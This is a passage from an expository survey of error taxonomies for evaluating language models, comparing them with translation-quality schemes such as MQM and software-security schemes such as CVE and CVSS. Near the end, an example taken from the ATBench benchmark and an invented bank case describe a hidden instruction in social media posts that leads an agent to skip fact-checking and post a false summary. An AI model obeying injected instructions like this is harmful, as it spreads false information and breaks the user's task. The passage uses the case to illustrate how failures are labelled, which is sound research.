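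The nine teams labelled summaries in very different ways. Some used crowd workers, some used trained annotators, and in some the researchers did the labelling themselves. They labelled whole summaries, sentences, spans or single words. Some recorded only whether a summary was consistent, one used a five-point scale, and another had separate codes for eight kinds of error. Six teams reported a kappa, with values from 0.34 to 0.81.

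Tang and colleagues first reduced every label to either consistent or inconsistent, which required some decisions. For example, one dataset counted omissions, additions and duplications as errors, and they relabelled summaries with only those faults as consistent.

They then found 100 summaries that appeared in more than one dataset with conflicting labels. In 98 cases, the conflict was between FRANK, which used crowd workers, and XSumFaith, which came from the 2020 study of one-sentence summaries and used trained annotators. FRANK has 1,000 XSum summaries, 250 from each of four systems, and Tang and colleagues describe the two datasets as covering the same summaries. If all 1,000 overlap, the datasets disagreed on about one in ten. Tang and colleagues settled the conflicts by their own judgement, which made the benchmark's labels consistent but could not show which dataset had applied the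 better rule.

One shared taxonomy classifies errors by whether they are intrinsic or extrinsic and whether they lie in a noun phrase or a predicate (roughly, the verb). *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (Chan, Zeng and Ji, 2023) illustrates the four combinations with a news story about a boy named David, who noticed that the house was on fire during a video call to his father.

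| Faulty summary | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| David was calling Maggie Smith | Extrinsic noun phrase | The article mentions no such person |
| David was calling Marcy Smith | Intrinsic noun phrase | She is in the article, but as his mother |
| David was eating | Extrinsic predicate | The article says nothing about a meal |
| David was engulfed | Intrinsic predicate | The article uses the word for the house |

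Tang and colleagues converted the labels of four datasets into these types, with an extra category for errors that span a whole sentence. They checked 30 faulty summaries from each of three datasets and found the conversion over 90% accurate. They corrected the 150 examples in the fourth by hand.

The 90% figure measures only whether the conversion respected the original label, not whether that label was right. In several cases, Tang and colleagues thought that an error labelled intrinsic was really extrinsic, or the reverse, and they attributed these mistakes to the original annotation. FRANK converted worst; its "entity error" could be either intrinsic or extrinsic, but the conversion treated every one as extrinsic. Its "out of article" error could concern a noun or a verb.

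The converted datasets still showed different error patterns for the same systems. For the summarizer BART, one XSum dataset recorded more intrinsic errors and another more extrinsic noun phrase errors. The articles may have differed, so this alone doesn't prove that the annotators drew the boundaries differently. But the mix of error types also differed greatly between FRANK and XSumFaith, which had labelled the same summaries. Tang and colleagues conclude that, even after conversion, earlier work disagrees about where the boundaries between categories lie.

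Two carefully made datasets support opposite conclusions about whether BART mostly distorts its source text or mostly adds information to it.

### Detectors that were good at old mistakes

AggreFact also revealed a problem unrelated to category names. Researchers use such datasets to test detectors, programs that judge whether a summary is consistent with its article. Tang and colleagues grouped the summaries by the generation of the system that wrote them and tested nine detectors on each group. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, on which guessing scores 50%.

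On CNN/DM, the detectors scored about ten points lower on average on summaries from the newest summarizers than on those from the oldest. The oldest systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, and produced 2,166 of the 3,100 test summaries. A single overall score therefore mostly reflected how well a detector caught errors that newer systems no longer made.

Pooling results across old and new summarizers could mislead. QAFactEval scored 80.3% on summaries from the oldest systems and 61.6% on those from the newest, while QuestEval scored 65.2% and 63.7%. Weighting each group by its size puts QAFactEval ahead by about 76% to 65%, but it had no lead on the newest summaries, the ones that mattered to anyone building a new system. The pattern did not hold on XSum, where several detectors did slightly better on the newest group, so the summarizer's age cannot fully explain the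 drop.

Chan and colleagues later used the unified labels to train a detector that predicts the type of error, keeping 4,489 examples after removing duplicates. This would have been difficult with four separate taxonomies, which is good evidence that even an imperfect crosswalk is useful. However, the detector also inherits any mistakes in the converted labels.

Chan and colleagues report that every detector they tested did better on summaries from old systems. Their own detector's F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms) was 48.6 on old systems and 35.1 on the newest. But its balanced accuracy barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.1%, and one rival detector's was higher on the newest systems. F1 falls when errors become rarer, even if a detector recognises them equally well. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from a different mix of errors rather than from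 subtler errors.

Both studies predate widespread use of large language models for summaries, and the systems they call state of the art are now obsolete, so their figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current models. Pooled scores remain a problem, however, because any benchmark that collects outputs over several years will contain many from systems that few people still use.

### Failures that the agent did not commit

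For agents, errors can enter before classification begins, because a team that classifies failed runs usually trusts the benchmark's verdict that they failed. Dong and colleagues, whose edits to MAST came up earlier, checked that verdict for 150 runs of computer-use agents from five benchmarks. The verdict was wrong for 23 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those runs, the agent had done the task but the scoring program rejected it. In the other seven, the task was broken.

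One agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the benchmark WebArena still recorded a failure. Another had to find a restaurant on the open web but ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. A third was asked to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

The errors were not evenly spread:

| Benchmark | Failures checked | Wrong verdicts | Share |
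|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 10 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose an agent has a recorded success rate of 50% on both WebArena and WorkArena. All five wrong verdicts on WebArena were rejections of acceptable work, so correcting for errors at that rate would raise the agent's success rate there to about 61% and leave its WorkArena rate at 50%. The agent would turn out to be better at WebArena's tasks than at WorkArena's, a difference missing from the published scores.

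That correction is very rough. Dong and colleagues checked only 23 failures, so the true share of wrong verdicts on WebArena could plausibly be from about 10% to 42%. They also checked no recorded successes, and a scoring program that rejects good work may accept bad work too. If it does, the corrected figure is too high.

Applying a taxonomy to all 150 runs would have wrongly attributed 23 failures to the agents. Annotators might have classified the runs with a CAPTCHA as planning or tool-use failures, and a developer might have spent weeks on a weakness that did not exist. A category for broken tasks and scoring errors would prevent this, but only if annotators see enough evidence to use it. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the records, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. GPT-5.5 then detected 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude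 detected 6 instead of 10.

### How much the categories are to blame

The differences in the 100-answer example and in the recalculated *AA-Omniscience* results come entirely from definitions, because the replies never change. Anyone with the counts of correct, wrong, partial and declined answers can recalculate the rates under a single definition in a minute. The confident-only rate also requires a label for hedging, which many benchmarks don't record.

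The choice of cut-off can reorder results even when the error categories stay the same. A detector gives each summary a score, and summaries that score below the cut-off count as inconsistent. When Tang and colleagues tuned the cut-offs separately for each dataset, a detector called SummaC-Conv came first of nine on the newest CNN/DM summaries, with 70.3%. With a single cut-off, it came fifth, with 61.0%, and QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2%, taking first place. The two tests also average over the datasets somewhat differently, and the margins of error are three or four points, so the cut-off may not explain all of the change. Vectara's leaderboard also uses a cut-off, counting any summary with a detector score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

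The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of model. On *SSP-Bench*, models got an average of 31.7% of numerical and statistical answers wrong, but fewer than 9% of answers about years, decades and historical periods. That gap of more than 22 percentage points is three times the gap between the best and worst models after the designers excluded one very small model. A benchmark with many statistics will therefore measure a much higher hallucination rate than one with many dates, even if both use the same definition and test the same models.

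Vectara measured much higher hallucination rates after it replaced the 1,000 articles in its benchmark with more than 7,700, some of them far longer and more technical. It had expected the increase, and rates were consistently higher for the complex articles. But it also rewrote the prompt to forbid models from inferring anything or using their own knowledge, so the new articles may not account for the whole increase.

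New questions need not change a ranking if everything else stays the same. Artificial Analysis compared net scores on the public and private questions of *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of only 0.2 points. Chance in picking individual questions therefore probably explains little of the disagreement between benchmarks, and differences in question type and scoring explain more.

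The effect of the annotators is harder to separate from the effect of the categories. In the audit of computer-use agents, two language models and two groups of people judged the same 104 runs. Claude Sonnet marked 7.7% of them as wrongly scored, GPT-5.5 marked 13.5%, and the two groups marked 13.5% and 20.2%. The sample included every run on which the models had disagreed, so the spread would be narrower in an ordinary sample. Annotators can also reach the same total while disagreeing about individual runs. GPT-5.5 and one of the groups both marked 13.5%, but kappa between the people and the models was never higher than 0.32.

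*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found that the share of summaries labelled as hallucinated changed when people reviewed the labels alongside a language model's reasons. The reasons may have helped reviewers catch errors that the first annotators missed, or may have led them to apply a different standard. The paper attributes part of the disagreement, including disagreement among the reviewers, to people's differing personal definitions of hallucination. If so, the annotators disagreed because the category was unclear, and it makes little sense to blame only one side.

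The conflict between FRANK and XSumFaith is the closest thing to a clean test, but it still doesn't separate the possible causes. Both datasets covered the same summaries, so neither the articles nor the generation of the summarizers can explain the conflict. But FRANK used crowd workers who labelled sentences with eight types of error, while XSumFaith used trained annotators who marked spans with two. FRANK's own annotators reached a kappa of only 0.53, so a second crowd with the same codebook would probably have produced some of the same conflicts. The conversion applied to the type labels also fit FRANK poorly.

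To separate these causes, a team could have crowd workers and trained annotators label the same summaries under both codebooks, using the same unit of annotation throughout. Comparing the labels by codebook and by annotator group would suggest which differences came from the categories and which from training. Tang and colleagues decided against large-scale relabelling because they feared that another version of the datasets would add to the confusion.

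## How translation and software security reached shared schemes

Translation companies and software security firms once struggled with incompatible error lists, as language model researchers do now. Both fields eventually settled on shared schemes, though neither agreed on everything. Their histories suggest what made agreement possible.

### Nine error lists and 145 kinds of mistake

In the 1990s, translation companies usually had a second linguist review their work, and the reviews could be inconsistent. One reviewer told an American company that a Korean manual was unusable and had to be redone from scratch, while another called the same translation excellent. Korean has seven levels of formality, and the first reviewer wanted a more formal one than the translator chose.

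Companies tried to make translation reviews more objective with scorecards, spreadsheets of error types, but each company wrote its own. Two lists spread more widely. SAE J2450, a standard for car service manuals, had six types of error. The LISA QA Model, for software and its documentation, had 18 or 21, because the model's own software and manual differed on the number. Most companies that used the LISA model changed it to suit their own needs.

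In 2012, QTLaunchPad, an EU-funded project led by the German research centre DFKI, set out to replace these lists. It compared nine error lists and checking tools and found 145 types of error. Only one type, failure to follow the agreed terminology, appeared in all nine, and only 23 appeared in more than one. The project combined most of them into Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which eventually contained 182 types.

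The Translation Automation User Society (TAUS) had meanwhile started a rival scheme, the Dynamic Quality Framework (DQF). In its slides, TAUS (2015) listed Adobe, Cisco, Dell, eBay, Google and Intel among the participants, and criticised the older lists for applying one standard of quality to every text and audience. DQF's error list had only six main categories, based on what translation companies and their customers said worked for them.

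Funding helped bring MQM and DQF together. In 2014, QTLaunchPad's reviewers warned that rival schemes would confuse the market, and recommended making integration a condition of funding for later projects on translation quality. DFKI and TAUS wrote the merger into their next application. MQM then rearranged its top level to match DQF's, and DQF adopted MQM's names. The merged list had 50 error types, and companies already using DQF only had to rename some of their categories.

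### A large catalogue, a small core and a separate severity

*The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the current design. The full catalogue, MQM-Full, is a tree of error types under seven broad headings, such as accuracy, terminology and style. Accuracy includes mistranslation, which includes false friends (words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning). MQM-Core is a small set of the most widely used types. A company is meant to pick the types it needs rather than use the full catalogue, and an annotator who can't decide between two narrow types can use the broader one above them.

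The tree also makes lists with different levels of detail easier to compare, because narrow error types can be added up under their common heading. Other lists can be mapped onto it, and *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework* describes such a mapping for the error categories in the American Translators Association's certification exam.

MQM defines accuracy as agreement with the source text, whereas many definitions of hallucination don't specify what the output should agree with. The 2015 version had a separate heading, "verity", for text that is faithful to the source but wrong for its readers. For example, an American manual might say that ground wires are bare copper. A faithful German translation would mislead electricians in Germany, where ground wires have green and yellow insulation.

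Annotators record severity separately from type. A minor error has little effect on how usable the text is, a major one seriously affects its meaning or use, and a critical one makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious harm. A fourth level, neutral, carries no penalty. The basic score subtracts penalty points per word from a perfect score:

score = 100 − 100 × (penalty points / number of words)

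Suppose a translation of a 250-word drug leaflet gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg (critical), leaves out a warning about alcohol (major) and contains three clumsy phrases (minor). The current default penalties are 25, 5 and 1, so the total is 25 + 5 + 3 = 33 points and the score is 86.8.

That result depends on which penalties count as standard. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) cites an older recommendation of 100, 10 and 1. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's suggested penalties as 10, 5 and 1.

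| Penalties (critical, major, minor) | Points for the leaflet | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 5, 1 | 33 | 86.8 |
| 100, 10, 1 | 113 | 54.8 |
| 10, 5, 1 | 18 | 92.8 |

All three scores are based on the same five labelled errors. Many companies also automatically fail any translation with even one critical error. That seems wise for this leaflet, since a score of 86.8 sounds respectable despite the critical error.

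Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated score, for which each customer sets a tolerance and assigns it an easily remembered pass mark. In their examples, a buyer of legal translation accepts five penalty points per thousand words and a buyer of technical help for users accepts 28, and both can use a pass mark of 85. A shared pass mark helps a manager who oversees many projects, but a score of 85 then represents more than five times as many penalty points per thousand words in one project as in the other.

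### Why WMT adopted MQM

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest between translation systems. In 2020, it ranked them by overall scores from 0 to 100. Crowd workers scored the Chinese-to-English translations, and a mix of researchers and translators scored the English-to-German ones. Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in many of the same translations using a version of MQM.

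The rankings changed a great deal under MQM. WMT had ranked one of three human translations into German last out of ten, but all three came ahead of every machine system under MQM. For Chinese to English, a professional's translation moved from below all eight machine systems in WMT's ranking to above them. WMT's metrics task, which tests how well automatic scores match human judgement, has used MQM as its standard since 2021.

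Agreement between annotators also improved. When the researchers grouped each annotator's segment scores into seven bands, agreement between pairs averaged 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese. Other professionals, who gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6 without marking errors, reached 0.30 and 0.17. These figures measure agreement about how bad a translation was, so they don't show whether annotators chose the same error categories.

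The study is weaker evidence for the categories. Professionals who gave only a single score ranked the systems in nearly the same order as MQM did. Much of the change therefore probably came from hiring professionals. Counting only the major errors also gave almost the same ranking as the full scheme. The categories were more useful for diagnosis. For instance, they showed that one system was outstanding in accuracy but average in fluency, while another was fluent but less accurate.

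### The contest that dropped the categories

*Error Span Annotation* (ESA; Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) then removed the error types. In the ESA method, annotators highlight each error, mark it minor or major, and then score the segment from 0 to 100.

The ESA study covered English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human, and included a new round of MQM. Both methods ranked 74 of the 78 pairs of translators (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's original MQM annotations. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM. MQM specialists also earned twice the hourly wage of ESA annotators, so annotating a paragraph with ESA cost about a third as much as with MQM.

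The two rounds of MQM gave little reason to keep the categories for ranking. About 50% of the errors overlapped between rounds, and 24% both overlapped and had the same category, so annotators who marked the same place agreed on the type of error only about half the time. The original round recorded 3.37 errors per segment and the new one only 0.53, a difference Kocmi and colleagues attribute mainly to the different groups of annotators. Using a shared taxonomy, the two rounds ranked the systems similarly but did not produce comparable error counts.

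ESA's advantage in agreement is less certain. Different annotators agreed with each other more when using ESA than when using MQM, but the two MQM rounds used different software and showed the translations in different orders, which probably lowered agreement under MQM.

Even without error types, annotators disagree about where an error begins and ends. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared rounds of human MQM annotation and found an overlap F1 of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical spans. Lommel and colleagues argue that such disagreement comes from the ambiguity of language rather than careless annotators. They recommend judging samples of more than 200 sentences, because a score for a single sentence is too uncertain to be useful.

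WMT's main contest now relies mostly on ESA. In 2025, it used MQM for only two language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025). For 2026, *In the Blind* (2026) counted 561,481 marked errors in the published annotations, and the error category field is empty for all of them.

This is a reasonable choice for a contest, which mainly needs a ranking, but a company that wants to retrain its translators needs to know whether they struggle with terminology or grammar. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that ESA lacks this breakdown, though someone could classify the highlighted errors later.

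### When "mistranslation" covers most of the errors

MQM's categories also fit some languages badly. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026) applied them to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects by six language models. "Mistranslation" accounted for 3,673 of 6,113 labelled errors, or 60%, and the next largest category for only 7%. Annotators had used "Mistranslation" as a catch-all for translations that missed the intent of a remark or the respect in a form of address, rendered proverbs literally, or slipped from the requested dialect into another or into formal standard Arabic.

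Magdy and colleagues responded with a new taxonomy organised by level of language, from social context down to garbled characters. Its largest category, standard Arabic used where the dialect was wanted, accounts for 15% of the errors, and use of the wrong dialect accounts for another 9%. Those two figures are more useful to a developer than a total for mistranslation.

But the team may not have needed a completely new scheme. Several of the old categories reappear with the same counts, including 357 omissions and 292 cases of awkward style. MQM's 453 additions equal the new scheme's 263 additions plus 190 hallucinations. The team seems to have kept many labels and moved them under new headings. It could probably have kept MQM's headings and split mistranslation into finer categories, which MQM's tree allows. The new arrangement puts dialect choice at the top, where Magdy and colleagues think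 it belongs, but makes comparison with earlier MQM results harder.

Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues (2024) also worried that a taxonomy designed around European languages would describe other languages poorly. But in *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows*, they adapted MQM for Asian languages instead of replacing it.

Mistranslation is a large category in other languages too. In Freitag and colleagues' data, it accounted for 33% of the errors in German and 42% of those in translations from Chinese. A shared category can therefore hide many differences between errors even when no one complains about it.

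### Three lists for one software flaw

Software security uses separate schemes to identify flaws, classify them by type and rate their severity. Before 1999, security tools used different names for the same flaw, so a company with two scanners could not easily tell whether they had found one problem or two. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) solved this by giving each publicly known flaw a number, which doesn't depend on agreement about the flaw's type or severity.

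Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, shows how they fit together. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords.

| Scheme | What it records | Maintainer | Entry for Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | The single flaw | MITRE, a US non-profit, with government funding | CVE-2014-0160 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | The type of weakness | MITRE | CWE-125, reading outside the permitted memory |
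| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | Severity, from 0 to 10 | FIRST, an international association of security teams | 7.5 in version 3.1 |

MITRE shares the work of numbering flaws with several hundred organisations, including large software companies, which assign CVE numbers for their own products. CWE is a tree of more than 900 weaknesses, with broad types above narrow ones, much like MQM.

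CVSS calculates severity from a few questions about how an attack works and what it damages. Heartbleed scores 3.89 for ease of attack, because an attacker needed neither a password nor any action by the victim. It scores 3.60 for impact, because it exposed secrets but did not let the attacker change data or shut the server down. CVSS adds the two scores and rounds up, which gives Heartbleed a severity of 7.5.

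People still argue about all three schemes, and some of the sharpest disputes are about severity. Heartbleed scored only 5.0, or "medium", under CVSS version 2, although many engineers considered it one of the worst flaws ever found. In 2023, the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores to CVE records, gave 9.8 to an old bug that could make the file-transfer program curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. Curl's lead developer objected that this wasn't a security flaw, and the database later reduced the score to 3.3. CVSS also measures severity rather than risk, so a flaw that nobody attacks can score higher than one that criminals use every day.

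Choosing a weakness type can be just as uncertain. The Apache foundation, which maintains the logging software Log4j, filed Log4j's notorious 2021 flaw under three CWE types. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database added a fourth.

Even flaw counts are hard to compare, because projects have different rules for what to count. Since 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have assigned CVE numbers to almost any bug fix that might affect security, arguing that nearly any bug in the kernel could be exploited. Their total rose steeply as a result, and a buyer who compared it with the total for a product with stricter rules for assigning CVE numbers would learn little about which was safer.

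CVE numbers remain useful because people who disagree about a flaw's severity can still be sure that they mean the same flaw. But the central system depends on MITRE's government contract, which came within a day of expiring in April 2025 before the US cybersecurity agency CISA extended it.

### Whether language models meet the same conditions

In both fields, someone maintained the shared lists. When EU funding for MQM ended, TAUS and later a volunteer group, the MQM Council, continued the work. Formal standards came afterwards, and companies and researchers evidently didn't wait for them. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* reports that ISO 5060's error types match MQM's top level. The American standards body ASTM had taken up MQM by 2018, but its *Subcommittee F43.03 on Language Translation* still lists the standard for this kind of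 evaluation as proposed.

For language models, MLCommons maintains AILuminate's list of hazards, but MAST and the rival definitions of hallucination belong to research teams that may move on to other subjects. The lack of a long-term maintainer is probably the easiest gap to fill, since a few volunteers could maintain a modest list. However, CVE nearly lost its funding, which is a reason not to depend on a single sponsor.

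A scheme's maintainer can't make anyone use it, but other organisations can require it. Pressure from the EU project's reviewers led to MQM and DQF being combined, and WMT's organisers decided what annotators in the contest would record. In software security, a company generally fails the payment card industry's external security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. US federal agencies must fix the flaws on a government list by set dates, and the list identifies each flaw by its CVE number.

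Few organisations have comparable power over error taxonomies for language models. The state laws on frontier models require categories only for catastrophic incidents. Conferences could ask researchers to use a shared codebook, but some would probably ignore the request, as some already ignore checklists that ask for annotation guidelines. The organiser of a large benchmark might do better, because it can collect the labels itself. But WMT's move to ESA suggests that organisers may drop categories that cost money and don't help them choose a winner. Hospitals and other large customers could also write a scheme into their contracts.

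Allowing local additions is less of an obstacle. MQM and CWE both let specialists add narrow types under broad ones, and researchers have already edited MAST and other language model taxonomies in a similar way. But those language model taxonomies lack an agreed place for additions where the next team can find and reuse them.

For language models, the hardest condition to meet is a common task. A translation evaluator always has a source text and a translation. A software flaw is usually in a particular product, and a patch can remove it. Language models write summaries, give medical advice, operate computers and provide companionship. A model may also succeed on a prompt once and fail on the same prompt the next time.

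CVE is difficult to copy for language models because its rules generally give separate numbers to flaws that developers can fix separately. If a model gives two patients the wrong dose, nobody may be able to tell whether the replies share a cause, and retraining might correct one but not the other. A shared system could still number individual failures, as the AI Incident Database does for reported incidents, without identifying the flaw behind them.

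MQM is easier to imitate for tasks that resemble translation. A summary also has a source text, so annotators could share a definition of accuracy and a short list of error types. Advice given without a source document is much harder to annotate this way, because annotators would first have to agree on what makes an answer correct. Seven Arabic dialects were enough to overload one of MQM's categories, so a single detailed list for everything language models do would probably overload its broadest categories even faster.

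## Proposals for a shared scheme

Language model researchers lack the common task that helped translators agree on error categories. Some have tried to make one list of errors broad enough for any task. Others record several labels for each failure, or let each system have its own list under a few common headings.

### One general list

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas with a method called ErrorMap, which needs almost no human labelling. ErrorMap starts with benchmark questions that a model got wrong. A second language model, the analyst, receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item and quotes the relevant text. It then gives the first major error a short label in its own words.

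One question asked what the drug Tasmar contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained what the drug treats, but left out the inactive ingredients listed in the reference answer. The analyst labeled this error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

Next, the model groups thousands of these labels into categories. It reads the labels in batches of up to 500, proposes categories with descriptions, revises the categories after each batch and reviews the final list for overlaps. It then assigns each error to one category. Repeating the procedure within a category produces subcategories.

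ErrorAtlas sampled 7,049 failures, about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. The largest of its 17 categories is missing required elements, with 15.6% of the errors, followed by misread specifications with 11.5%. Factual errors, which receive far more research attention, account for 5.7%. These shares depend on the choice of benchmarks, and 14 of the 35 datasets test whether models call software functions correctly.

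The categories covered 95.2% of the sampled errors. To test the labels, another model received each error with its assigned category and a second category picked at random, and chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is easy, since guessing would score 50% and the random alternative is often absurd, such as "inappropriate refusal" for a miscalculation. The model seldom had to choose between similar categories such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning".

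Repeating the analysis was a harder test. The team reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 25 of them, the two labels named different errors. When the team rebuilt the whole taxonomy with new wording and a larger sample, 15 of the 17 categories had a counterpart, but some of the matches are loose, such as "naming/symbol error" with "data retrieval or lookup error". A smaller model with a smaller sample recovered only about half of the categories.

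The finer levels also needed human editing. "Inappropriate refusal" means refusing without good reason, yet one of its subcategories is "failure to refuse disallowed", which is the opposite mistake. If the total for this category rose, a developer could not tell whether the model had become too cautious or too permissive.

### Whether the labels show causes

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues present ErrorMap as a way to find out why models fail. Their instructions tell the analyst to focus on the model's thinking, but the analyst sees only text. They acknowledge that a model which says mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome may have a fact wrong or may have confused the roles of two molecules. Rewording the question, as Kim and colleagues do, would provide some evidence about whether the model can produce the right fact.

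The analyst also relies on the answer key. One history question quoted a 1931 speech in which Stalin warned that Russia's backwardness had led to "continual beatings", and asked which later Soviet decision the speech best supported. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, but the correct answer in the key was the Warsaw Pact. The analyst concluded that the model had mistaken a call for military security for a call for technological prestige. Since Stalin was urging industrial managers to catch up, a historian might defend the model's choice.

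ErrorAtlas is therefore an output-based scheme, even though some of its category names sound like mechanisms. It can still help with repairs. If answers often omit something the question required, a developer can add a completeness check without knowing the cause.

Researchers can look for the causes of an agent's errors by changing one step of a run and rerunning the rest. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step without changing how the agent chooses its actions, and measures how the results change. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a language model propose corrections to a step and counts the step as a cause if any correction leads to success. This rule is lenient, because a good correction late in a run may make up for an earlier mistake, and trying more corrections will tend to count more steps as causes. When the run cannot be repeated, *CausalFlow* uses a predicted result, which is even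 weaker evidence.

Even experts disagree about where failures begin. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

### Several labels for one failure

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels each unsafe agent run by cause, behaviour and harm instead of choosing one of the three. The cause, called the risk source, is the earliest factor that made the run unsafe. The failure mode is the agent's main unsafe behaviour, and the real-world harm is the main consequence that occurred or was clearly intended. Each label comes from its own list, and the three lists have 32 categories in total, which allow 1,120 combinations.

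The benchmark has 1,000 runs, of which 497 are unsafe. For each unsafe run, the team first chose three labels, then had language models write the task, the tool outputs and the agent's replies to match. Five of the researchers later audited every run. They corrected at least one label in 129 of the unsafe runs, or 26%.

Three graduate students then independently labelled 50 unsafe runs. The table shows their average agreement with the final labels alongside the accuracy of two models on all the unsafe runs. AgentDoG is a small model trained to assess agent runs.

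| Axis | Categories | Students | GPT-5.4 | AgentDoG | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 84.7% | 33.6% | 46.8% | 12.5% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67.3% | 13.5% | 16.5% | 7.1% |
| Harm | 10 | 84.7% | 30.2% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The students' figures are raw agreement, not kappa. At most 67% of their records can have matched on all three labels, and if mismatches on different axes were unrelated, about 48% did.

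GPT-5.4, no longer a current model, flagged 87% of the unsafe runs, but nearly a third of the runs it flagged were safe. It was much worse at identifying what the agent had done wrong. Similarly, when Pitre and colleagues asked models to label whole debates, the models sometimes recovered the broad categories but did especially badly on the detailed ones. Automatic labelling takes little human effort, but these results are a reason to check it against human labels before relying on the counts.

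The risk-source axis is mainly useful for outside threats. It has separate categories for several kinds of malicious input and compromised tools, but only one for failures that begin inside the model. In the leaflet example, a learned dose that overrode the leaflet and a passage the model missed would both fall into that single category.

Because the team wrote the runs to fit the categories, the benchmark can't show how well the categories fit real failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring categories to come from documented failures of deployed agents.

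### A complete record of one failure

In one ATBench example, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip verification and post a summary of social media to Discord, a chat service.

Suppose the user had asked the agent to summarize posts about a bank and check any claims against the bank's website. In this invented version, several posts falsely said that the bank had frozen withdrawals, and one contained a hidden line telling the agent to skip the check. The record takes three labels from ATBench and adds information that later researchers would need.

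| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure event | Full log of the run |
| Unit of annotation | Whole run, with the posting step marked |
| Reference | The bank's website on that date |
| Error in the output | Contradicts the reference |
| Risk source | Indirect prompt injection (a malicious instruction in outside content) |
| Failure mode | Failure to validate tool outputs |
| Harm | Damage to public information; effect on readers unknown |
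| Uncertainty expressed | No |
| User noticed | Unknown |
| Change that corrected it | Removing the hidden line; the agent then checked the website |

The summary is accurate when checked against the posts but false when checked against the website, so the entry for the reference determines whether it contains an error. Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination would require the same choice. The entry for uncertainty lets others recalculate an error rate that counts only confident mistakes.

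Even with separate fields, some errors fit more than one label. If the agent read the posts through a search tool, the source could also be "corrupted tool feedback", which includes hidden instructions in a tool's output. Skipping the check also fits "procedural deviation". ATBench tells annotators to choose the label most central to the chain of events, but two careful annotators could still choose differently. Keeping the log lets a later team apply a different rule.

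### A separate list for each system

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on MAST, argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that a list of error categories written in advance cannot anticipate every agent's role and task. Their method, AdaMAST, sets only three headings in advance, based on where a repair would be made: the software around the agents, a particular agent's role, or knowledge of the task. Language models write all the categories under these headings from the agent system's logs.

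The models first identify the roles and recurring problems in a sample of runs, then propose categories and remove duplicates. Four models then label unseen runs in batches of five and discuss their labels. The list of categories passes if average kappa on broad areas of failure reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 70%. Otherwise, the method merges, adds or renames categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. The team notes that passing shows the labels are consistent, not that they are correct.

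AdaMAST checked correctness using TRAIL, a set of 117 agent runs that four software engineers had labelled with 20 categories. A panel of four models labelled the runs under both taxonomies. The panel's agreement with the engineers was 0.682 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 with TRAIL's, which is surprising because the engineers had used TRAIL's.

Two overlapping categories in TRAIL may explain part of the gap. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that "goal deviation", a planning error, and "instruction non-compliance", a reasoning error, mean practically the same thing. In one run, both labels describe the same skipped search. The kappa values compare only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system), so a panel that chose one of these labels where the engineers chose the other could appear to disagree with them. The 0.682 figure also counts a category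 if any of the four models chose it. When at least three had to choose it, agreement fell to 0.307.

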